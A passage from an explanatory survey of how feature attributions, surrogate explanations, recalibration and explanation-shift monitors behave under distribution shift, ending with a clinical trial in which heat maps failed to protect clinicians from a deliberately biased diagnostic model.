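Sufficiency barely changed on average, but comprehensiveness rose for every method. It also rose for randomly ranked words in 10 of the 12 pairings. A random ranking cannot become more faithful, so something other than faithfulness must have raised the scores.

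One possible cause is the level of confidence. Suppose a two-class model's log odds are 4 for a full review, 2 without the highlighted words and 0 for an empty text. If reviews in a new domain give the model half as much evidence, the log odds become 2, 1 and 0. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.21 to 0.39, even though the highlighted words supply half of the log odds in both cases. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ would produce the same rise without any change in the reviews.

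Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method in a new domain only if it scores above the random ranking. Scaled attention, the third row of the table, did so consistently, but the other methods beat the random ranking in comprehensiveness by no more than about 0.06 on average. For a model trained on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews, the random ranking scored 0.27, at least as high as three of the five methods.

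They also suggest that a larger lead over random words means a more faithful explanation, but the lead also depends on confidence. If random words account for a quarter of the log odds in the example above, the lead grows from 0.15 to 0.23 when the evidence halves. The random baseline can show that an explanation is better than chance, but the size of the lead is hard to compare between domains.

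Like other deletion tests, both measures rely on unnatural inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this by adding a component that detects missing words and adjusts the output. On one dataset, this raised the combined score of random attributions from −0.16 to 0.50 without changing how well the model classified full texts. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that what replaces the missing input can also change which attribution method ranks as most faithful.

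### Changes over time and built-in explanations

*On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) examined attributions on texts from a different period than the training data. Across six tasks, measured faithfulness rose for some attribution methods and fell for others. An attention-based method was again the most robust.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. A select-then-predict model first selects some words and then classifies the text using only those words, so the explanation contains everything the second stage receives. In 9 of the 12 pairings, one such model did not perform significantly worse than a similar network given the full text. But the gap was sometimes large. When both were trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, the select-then-predict model had an F1 score (a measure of classification performance)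 of 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text network. The selected words also do not explain why the first stage selected them, and that selection could depend on a spurious feature.

### Simple models that imitate the original

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, such as a short set of rules, fitted to imitate a complex one. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same output. LIME fits a surrogate to explain a single prediction, but a surrogate can also approximate a whole model.

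High fidelity on familiar data does not show that the surrogate uses the same features. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The original model answers "yes" when $x_2 \geq 0$ and the surrogate when $x_1 \geq 0$, so they always agree. If both features are normally distributed around zero with correlation $\rho$, fidelity is

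$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which falls from 100% to 67% when the correlation drops to 0.5, and to 50% when it disappears. A surrogate for the earlier wolf classifier could similarly name the animal instead of the snow and still fit the training photographs perfectly. It would hide the spurious feature until the shift that made the feature dangerous.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested surrogate explanations of a neural network on records of patients, school pupils and defendants released on bail. They fitted each explanation to data from one county, school district or state, and measured its fidelity both there and in another.

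| Explanation | Bail, familiar | Bail, new | School, familiar | School, new | Diabetes, familiar | Diabetes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE (rules) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ROPE (several sets of rules) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

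ROPE is their own method. It fits the surrogate $E$ to the original model $B$ under the worst of a set $\Delta$ of small changes to a few features:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ penalises disagreement. In the two-feature example, changing $x_2$ alone would expose a surrogate that used $x_1$.

The researchers varied one property of the synthetic data at a time. When they changed the correlations between features, the most relevant case for spurious features, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity. MUSE lost the most, closely followed by LIME and SHAP. When the means or variances changed instead, LIME and SHAP lost only slightly more fidelity than ROPE, but MUSE lost fidelity after even small changes in the means.

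The loss of fidelity comes partly from applying old explanations to new data. LIME and SHAP normally produce a new explanation for each input, but here a few explanations from the familiar data were reused for all the other inputs. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared old and new explanations. Explanations from an earlier model still identified many of the features that influenced a newer model, but new explanations captured more of the newer model's decisions. Even when the model was unchanged, its explanations became slightly less faithful on later data.

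### Miscalibration inside the explanation

Computing a new explanation does not fully solve the problem, because LIME and many Shapley methods run the model on altered inputs. These inputs are themselves out-of-distribution, so a classifier that is calibrated on the original inputs can be overconfident on the altered ones.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive, and still gives it 90% without the word "delicious". The word's importance is then 5 percentage points. If only 75% of shortened reviews with a score of 90% are positive, a calibrated model would have given the word 20 points.

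Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derive a general formula for the importance of a group of features $S$. They define it as the reduction in the model's average log loss when it sees $S$ with the other features altered, compared with an input in which every feature is altered. This equals

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \text{CE}(f_S).$$

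The first term measures how far $f_\emptyset$, the output on a fully altered input, is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. The second is the information that the output $f_S$ carries about the label $Y$, and the third is the calibration error of $f_S$. Two equally informative groups of features can therefore receive different importance because the model is worse calibrated when given only one group than when given only the other.

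A second theorem bounds how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but the bound is too loose to be useful. At 95% probability, it allows a mean squared error of at least 4.9, yet the error can never exceed 4 because Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1.

The remedy, ReCalX, uses a different temperature for each level of alteration:

1. Take labelled examples, 200 in the experiments, and make ten altered copies of each at every level, such as 10–20% of the features replaced.
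2. Fit a separate temperature to the copies at each level.
3. When computing an explanation, divide the model's logits by the temperature for the share of features altered.

The next table shows the largest calibration error across all levels of alteration when the researchers replaced parts of ImageNet photographs with a constant value. They used a measure related to log loss, so the numbers are not comparable with ECE.

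| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

For the Vision Transformer, ordinary temperature scaling made calibration on altered photographs worse, as it had on corrupted photographs in some earlier tests.

The explanations improved too. On a dataset about electricity, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest and retraining the model increased its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. Small changes to an image also altered its explanation less. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that the corrected heat maps more closely matched the positions of objects and the regions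 people considered important. This match is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may not have relied on those regions.

Recalibration also changes what the explanation describes. In the "delicious" example, deleting the word lowers the original model's output by only 5 points. The corrected figure of 20 reflects how informative the word is about the label, but an auditor may want to know how the model itself reacts, including its mistakes. Decker and colleagues fitted and tested ReCalX on the same datasets, so it is unclear whether its temperatures would work for altered inputs from a new domain.

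### Explanations from internal features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for unexpected spurious features. These can identify active concepts without altering the input. They learn a "dictionary" of directions in the model's internal activations and describe each activation as a combination of a few of them. A distribution shift can move the activations away from these directions. For example, if a dictionary had only one direction and the activations moved to a line 30 degrees from it, the dictionary would not capture a quarter of their squared length.

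Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this mismatch as

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

where each $\Pi$ projects activations onto a small set of main directions, for the new data and for the dictionary. With the 64 directions they used in the language model GPT-2 Small, the maximum is 11.3. For one type of dictionary, the mismatch was 5.9 on familiar text, 6.2 on newer web pages and 9.8 on financial filings. For sparse autoencoders it was already 9.8 on familiar text, so not all of the mismatch came from the shift.

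Their method rotates the dictionary towards the main directions in the new data and then refits it to reconstruct the new activations. It needs no labels and takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models they tested. They measured comprehensiveness by removing internal features instead of words. This version of the score can exceed 1. For the first type of dictionary in GPT-2, the score rose from 1.03 to 1.62 on financial filings and from 0.74 to 0.96 on prompts designed to provoke false answers.

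The researchers prove that a smaller mismatch lowers a limit on reconstruction error, but they don't prove that it makes explanations more faithful. On the prompts designed to provoke false answers, rotation alone reduced the mismatch to zero but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, although much of the mismatch remained. The researchers also chose the method's settings using comprehensiveness on separate text from the new domain, which may have favoured the method on that measure.

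### An unstable explanation or a real difference

Attributions can differ between domains even if they are faithful and the model has not changed. The earlier bird classifier has log odds of $2v + 4s$. For a photograph of a waterbird on water ($v = s = 1$), the background $s$ contributes two thirds of the total. If less water is visible and $s$ falls to 0.25, the background contributes one third. The weights are the same, but the model relies less on the background for the second photograph.

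Two models can also rely on different words in the same text. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example of the review "Work great and sound good". The classifiers trained on music and instrument reviews relied more on "sound good", while the one trained on pantry reviews relied mostly on "Work great", probably because grocery reviews rarely mention sound.

Other differences come from the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used a controlled task in which neither particular words nor their positions should have helped the model, and found that attribution methods still tended to score some words or positions higher than others. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), classifiers from separate training runs gave the same answer for the vast majority of recordings, but their attributions usually agreed poorly. The attribution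 methods may have been unreliable, or the classifiers may have reached the same answers in different ways.

An engineer can start to separate these causes by running the explanation method several times on the same model and prediction. Any variation must then come from random sampling in the method. If two models' attributions differ by more than this, the engineer can edit the words whose attributions differ and see whether the models respond differently. Separating the causes also matters when a company uses changes in attributions as an alarm, because random variation could set it off.

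### Choosing a model with ten examples

Even a stable difference between attributions is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested whether attributions help an engineer choose between models that perform similarly on familiar data. The engineer has ten labelled examples from a new domain and wants to know which model will work better there.

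One task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Models often learn to answer "yes" when the questions share most of their words. The new examples break this shortcut by swapping words, such as by pairing a question about what makes a good person bad with one about what makes a bad person good. Another task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second. A shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence appears inside the first, but "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" does not imply "The manager knew the athlete". A third test uses clauses that follow words such as "unless".

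The researchers designed attribution measures for each shortcut, such as the average attribution to the swapped words, and ranked a model lower the more it appeared to rely on the shortcut. They made models of varying quality by adding different amounts of new-domain data to the training data. The table shows how often each method ranked two models correctly, over hundreds of random draws of ten examples.

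| Ranking method | Swapped words | Sentence inside another | Clause after "unless" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Average confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Best attribution measure designed for the shortcut | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| General attribution measures | 57–74% | 50–69% | 51–75% |

On the swapped words, choosing the more confident model would have been wrong more than 90% of the time. The best attribution measures were much more useful than confidence, but only slightly better than accuracy on the first two tests. Attribution measures may be more valuable when an engineer has no labels, because they use only the text and the model's predictions.

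However, as with the planted hospital tags, it helped that the researchers knew which shortcut would fail and designed the measures for it. The general measures, which did not depend on this knowledge, did worse than counting correct answers in all three tests.

Attributions were also harder to interpret when the models had different designs. The best attribution measures ranked these models correctly 83% of the time, compared with 61% for accuracy on the ten examples, but each dataset had only three pairs of models. In a closer look at five pairs on the swapped-word task, one measure picked the better model at least 99% of the time for two pairs and never for two others. It consistently distinguished the models but did not reliably show which would work better.

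## Census income models in other states: monitoring attributions instead of confidence

A company may collect thousands of new records before it learns which of its model's predictions were right. Until then, it cannot measure accuracy, but it can check whether the model is behaving differently. Many monitoring tools compare new inputs or outputs with older ones. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing feature attributions instead, and tried the method on models built from US census data. An explanation shift is a change in the distribution of a model's attributions between two datasets.

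### How the detector works

The method needs no labels for the new records:

1. Train the model on the original data.
2. Calculate Shapley values for held-out original records and for the new records.
3. Mark each set of Shapley values "old" or "new", and train a second classifier, the detector, to tell them apart.
4. Measure the detector's AUC on records it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot distinguish old attributions from new ones, and a higher value means a larger shift.
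5. If the detector is a logistic regression, read its weights to find the features whose attributions changed.

The Shapley values for a record add up to the difference between the model's output for that record and its average output. If the distribution of outputs changes, the distribution of attributions must therefore change too. Attributions can also change when the distribution of outputs stays the same, so monitoring them can in principle detect shifts that monitoring outputs would miss.

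### A change in correlation

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each follow a standard normal distribution in both the old and new data. Their correlation is 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new. The target is $X_1 X_2$ plus a little noise, and the model is a set of boosted decision trees.

The researchers compared 50,000 old records with 50,000 new ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the two features, so the test found no change in either. For the attributions, both p-values were below $10^{-147}$.

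A short calculation shows why. If the model has learned the product $x_1 x_2$, knowing only one feature tells it nothing on average, because the other feature averages zero. The two features therefore share the output equally:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2.$$

With no correlation, this is positive for half of the records. With a correlation of 0.2, the two features have the same sign more often, and the share rises to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(0.2)/\pi$, or about 56%. The difference is modest, but 50,000 records are more than enough to detect it.

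However, each attribution here is half of the output, so a test on the outputs would also catch the shift. Mougan and colleagues' comparison of monitors confirms this.

For a model that adds the features, attributions can be worse than outputs at detecting a shift. With the standard formula for independent features, the attribution to $x_i$ in the model $x_1 + x_2$ is $x_i$ minus its average. A change in correlation does not change the distribution of each attribution, so a logistic regression on the attributions could not detect it, but the variance of the output rises from 2 to 2.4. Mougan and colleagues do find that the attributions of linear models change, but they use a version of Shapley values that estimates an absent feature from the others, based on the correlation in the new data.

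### A feature the model ignores

A monitor also should not raise an alarm when a change cannot affect the predictions. Mougan and colleagues added a third feature unrelated to the target and raised it by one standard deviation in the new data. A test on that feature detected a shift, but tests on the outputs and the attributions did not. A feature that never changes the output has a Shapley value of zero, whatever the feature's value is.

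This prevents false alarms when, for example, a survey office renumbers its forms and the model doesn't use the form number. If the model had learned to rely on the form number, a spurious feature, its attributions would change and the detector could raise an alarm.

### Contributions that cancel out

In another example, the target is $X_1 + X_2$ and the model has learned this sum exactly. In the old data, $X_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $X_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The table shows a typical record from each dataset, with attributions measured relative to the old averages of 0.5 and 1.5.

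| Record | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The outputs have the same distribution in both datasets, so no monitor that uses only outputs could detect the change. The attributions to $x_1$ run from −0.5 to 0.5 in the old data and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the new data, so the detector could separate the two datasets perfectly. A test on the raw features would also detect the change here, but it would not show whether the model used those features.

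If the target is still $X_1 + X_2$ in the new population, the model is still exactly right. If $X_1$ no longer matters there, the model is badly wrong, but its outputs and attributions are the same as in the first case. The alarm gives an engineer a reason to check whether the model's weight on $X_1$ is still correct, which requires labels or knowledge of the subject.

### California models in other places

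For a more realistic test, the researchers trained boosted trees on census survey records from California in 2014. They compared the model's attributions for the 2014 records with its attributions for 2018 records from California, other states and Puerto Rico. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the method's lead developer, gives the fullest results.

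| Prediction | Largest explanation shift | Features the detector identified there |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Puerto Rico | Place of birth |
| Employment | Puerto Rico | Citizenship, military service |
| Same address as a year ago | Puerto Rico | Citizenship |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Kansas | Place of birth, race, working hours |

For income and commuting, the 2018 California records were closest to the original ones. For employment, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 in most states, so the attributions in those states differed only slightly from those in California.

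The results depend on the prediction task as well as the place, which is an advantage over comparing raw records, but they may also depend on details of the set-up. For the same commuting task, the 2023 paper reports the largest shift in Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the main feature. In another test, half of the new records came from an ethnic group missing from the training data, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across models and detectors. An engineer therefore cannot treat a particular AUC as a fixed measure of how serious a shift is.

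Mougan Navarro also compared the method with seven other monitors while gradually increasing a known shift. In one experiment, the correlation between two synthetic features grew. In the other, a growing share of the records in an income dataset came from a group missing from the training data. The table shows how strongly each monitor's reading correlated with the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect linear correlation. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another.

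| What the monitor compares | Growing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Outputs, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Outputs, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Outputs, with a KS test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Estimated uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
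| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, with KS tests on single features | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Attributions were the most consistent, but the Wasserstein distance between outputs came close in every column. Tests on single features detected the new group just as well but were useless for the change in correlation. The input classifier probably did poorly in the first column because a logistic regression on raw features cannot represent such a change.

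The clearer benefit of attributions is that they show which features are involved in a change in the model's behavior. An engineer could use an output test to detect that an income model behaves differently in Puerto Rico, but would need something like the detector's weights to connect the change to place of birth.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Engineers can also apply output tests to the softmax probabilities of an image classifier. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, cite evidence that KS tests on these probabilities can detect artificial changes, such as rotated images, from about 200 examples. They also note that different input distributions can produce the same outputs, so these tests cannot detect every shift.

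Detectron tries to single out shifts that could make a model unreliable. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. It then repeats this with unseen inputs from the original distribution and compares the two rates of disagreement. Each disagreement gets a small weight so that agreement on the training data remains the priority. With ten new inputs, each has a weight of 1/11, so all ten together count for less than one training example.

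In the earlier photographs, every wolf stood in snow. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the snow both fit those photographs, so a new classifier could match the original on all of them and still disagree about a wolf on grass. It would be much less likely to disagree about another wolf in snow. Detectron can therefore show, without attributions and from as few as ten new inputs, that the training data do not determine the answer, but it does not show which rule is right.

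### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A company usually wants to know how accurate its model still is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate this with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled, held-out examples from the original distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those examples exceeds. If accuracy is 90%, the threshold is the level that 90% of them exceed.
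3. Count how many new, unlabelled examples exceed the threshold. If 72% do, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

ATC does not need calibrated scores. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling moves the threshold and the scores together, so the estimate stays the same.

The table gives the average error of three estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as how often two separately trained models give different answers. This version of ATC uses the entropy of the class probabilities instead of the highest probability.

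| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living17, same varieties of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living17, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was much better than average confidence on all these shifts, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points on new varieties of animals and objects. A company could not safely use such an inaccurate estimate to decide whether to keep using a model.

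ATC can work even when a model relies on a spurious feature. In a simplified version of Garg and colleagues' example, suppose a bird classifier's log odds are $v + s$. The sign of $v$ always matches the bird, and the size of $v$ is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. The background $s$ is +1 or −1. When the background matches the bird, the classifier is always right. When it conflicts, the classifier is wrong if the size of $v$ is below 1, which happens 40% of the time. ATC works here because the same share of birds with a conflicting background, 40%, get less than 60% confidence, and no bird with a matching background does.

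If 10% of the original photographs have a conflicting background, 4% of predictions are wrong and 4% have confidence below 60%, so ATC sets its threshold at 60%. If half of the new photographs have a conflicting background, both shares rise to 20%, and ATC estimates the error rate exactly. But only half of the birds below the threshold are misclassified, so an accurate estimate for the whole collection doesn't reliably show which predictions are wrong.

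The estimate fails if the birds also become harder to recognise. If the size of $v$ ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, 80% of birds with a conflicting background are misclassified, but only 60% fall below the threshold. When half the backgrounds conflict, the true error rate is 40%, but ATC estimates 30%.

### Why no monitor can always predict accuracy

Garg and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable, because estimating accuracy without new labels requires assumptions about the kind of shift. Recalibrating without new labels also requires such assumptions.

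For example, suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a test is positive. Half of the original patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 36% of tests are positive. Under covariate shift, each test result implies the same chance of illness as before, and accuracy is 83%. Under label shift, the test is still positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so only 10% of the new patients are ill, and accuracy is 72%. The inputs, outputs, confidence scores and attributions are identical in both cases, so no monitor could distinguish them without labels.

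Claims for explanation shift became more modest over time. The workshop paper *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a better indicator of falling predictive performance than existing monitors. The 2023 paper says that the method cannot predict a loss of accuracy, and the journal version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), is about identifying changes in a model's behaviour. The thesis adds that the method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so it would miss the change in the earlier example, where a recession makes borrowers default more often.

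Mougan Navarro also found that LIME performed about as well as Shapley values in the detector, but warned that LIME's unstable explanations could cause false alarms or missed shifts.

### Explaining a change in average predictions

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in a model's average output to changes in the population. It follows the branches of a decision tree and divides the change in output among the proportions of records that take each branch.

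Suppose a loan model approves 20% of applicants without a job, 40% of workers earning less than $50,000 and 80% of other workers. The share of applicants with a job rises from 70% to 80%, and the share of workers earning less than $50,000 falls from 50% to 25%. The average approval rate then rises from 48% to 60%. If employment changes first, it adds 4 percentage points and earnings add 8. If earnings change first, they add 7 and employment adds 5. Shapley values average the two orders, so they attribute 4.5 points to employment and 7.5 to earnings.

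For a model made of many trees, SHAPSHIFT analyses each tree and uses the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it fits a tree designed for this purpose. Bewley and colleagues tested SHAPSHIFT on 250 shifts between states and years in census data. For every type of model, less than 6% of the change remained unexplained on average.

The researchers checked the attributions by reweighting the records to match one new proportion at a time and measuring the effect on the average prediction. For neural networks, the median correlation between these effects and the attributions was 0.998. Two adapted methods that pair similar old and new records scored 0.875 and 0.755 on comparable checks, and took about ten times as long.

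SHAPSHIFT explains changes that an output monitor has already found. In the example with swapped ranges, the average output stays at 2, so SHAPSHIFT would have nothing to explain. A change in the average isn't necessarily an error. For example, a bank should probably approve more loans if its applicants have higher incomes.

### Attributions for a single input

All these monitors need a collection of new inputs, but a user with one photograph needs to know whether to trust the model on it. *GAIA* (2023) introduced an OOD detector based on the gradients that many heat maps use. The detector calculates these gradients for each value in the network's internal feature maps. Far more of them are exactly zero on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

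One version, GAIA-Z, calculates the share of non-zero gradients in each feature map, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared shares. With two maps, shares of 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.36, and shares of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.92. The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each map and takes all the classes into account. The user receives a number and doesn't have to interpret a heat map.

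The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepts (its FPR95), averaged over several collections. The strongest alternative is the best of the other detectors in the same comparison.

| Familiar data and network | Maximum confidence | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 50.6% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% (ASH) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 46.3% | 18.0% | 18.8% | 37.1% (ODIN) |
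| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% (ReAct) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 81.3% | 38.6% | 36.3% | 66.1% (nearest images) |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 77.0% | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% (ASH) |

Both versions were much better than confidence on average, so the gradients contained information that the highest probability did not. But ASH, which modifies the network's internal activations, did better on ImageNet after careful tuning. GAIA-Z could also do worse than confidence on some images. With the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 87% of TinyImageNet pictures, compared with 77% for confidence.

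The tests also did not isolate pictures that share a spurious feature with the training data, the kind most detectors had failed to detect on Waterbirds. And GAIA performs poorly on Vision Transformers, so its advantage over confidence may not extend to the many image models that use this design.

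## Hospital clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

Monitoring software can reduce attributions to a single number, but a clinician has to interpret a heat map. In a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and other University of Michigan researchers tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a model that relies on irrelevant features. The US Food and Drug Administration had encouraged developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

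### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The researchers recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They asked each clinician to assess nine patients with acute respiratory failure, based on the patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. A patient could have any combination of the three.

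According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, clinicians saw two patients without a model, six with one, and a final patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six cases used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the clinicians did not know which was which.

The models scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see both scores and heat maps, and 231 to see only scores. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of showing heat maps alongside the scores.

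The trial's registry record, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three built-in biases:

| Diagnosis | When the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or above |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | The X-ray had been through a particular image filter |

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the model gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

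The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that uses a network's internal feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid that records where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each one by its average gradient and adds them up:

$$H = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $m$ is the number of cells in the grid and $f_c$ is the output for the diagnosis. Clinicians saw a heat map only when the score was above 50.

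To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. In one example, the heat map highlighted the patient's bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought such maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

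### What the heat maps changed

Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how this changed.

| Model | Information shown | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scores | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Scores and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | Scores | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
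| Biased | Scores and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Most of the harm came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

A full recovery is very unlikely, since even the upper end of the interval is less than two thirds of the estimated 11.3-point loss. But the heat maps could have recovered half of the loss, or made accuracy slightly worse. Judging by the interval's width, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 7 points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 3. The result is good evidence against relying on heat maps as the main safeguard, but only weak evidence that they have no effect.

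Heat maps also improved accuracy by about 1.5 points with the standard model, which is similar to the estimate for the biased model, although neither estimate is precise. If clinicians had used the heat maps mainly to recognise bias, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model.

A small benefit from heat maps could still matter to a hospital. If these averages held regardless of how many predictions were biased, the model would improve overall accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than 20% of cases without heat maps, or fewer than 33% with them. However, the trial imprecisely measured the effects that determine the difference between these limits.

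The results show how clinicians respond when a model gives a high score for the wrong reason, a problem that distribution shift can cause. The researchers built the bias into the model and did not study a shift, so we can't tell from their results how often a shift would produce such errors.

Recalibration could lower the biased pneumonia scores, but neither the recalibrated scores nor a heat map centred on the bones would show which patients aged 80 or older had pneumonia. At best, the heat map would lead the clinician to ignore the score and diagnose the patient unaided.

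### Why clinicians may have missed the warning

A heat map shows where a model found evidence, but not what the evidence was. To use the pneumonia map, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone can reveal age, and conclude that the score was weak evidence about infection. Jabbour similarly told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The investigators who found flaws in COVID-19 models had an advantage because they already suspected the data and could edit X-rays to test their ideas.

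Many clinicians may also not have known how such models fail. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, 181 of 259 clinicians had never used a decision support tool in practice. But general training may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

The review also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced radiologists, and it fell further among inexperienced ones, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

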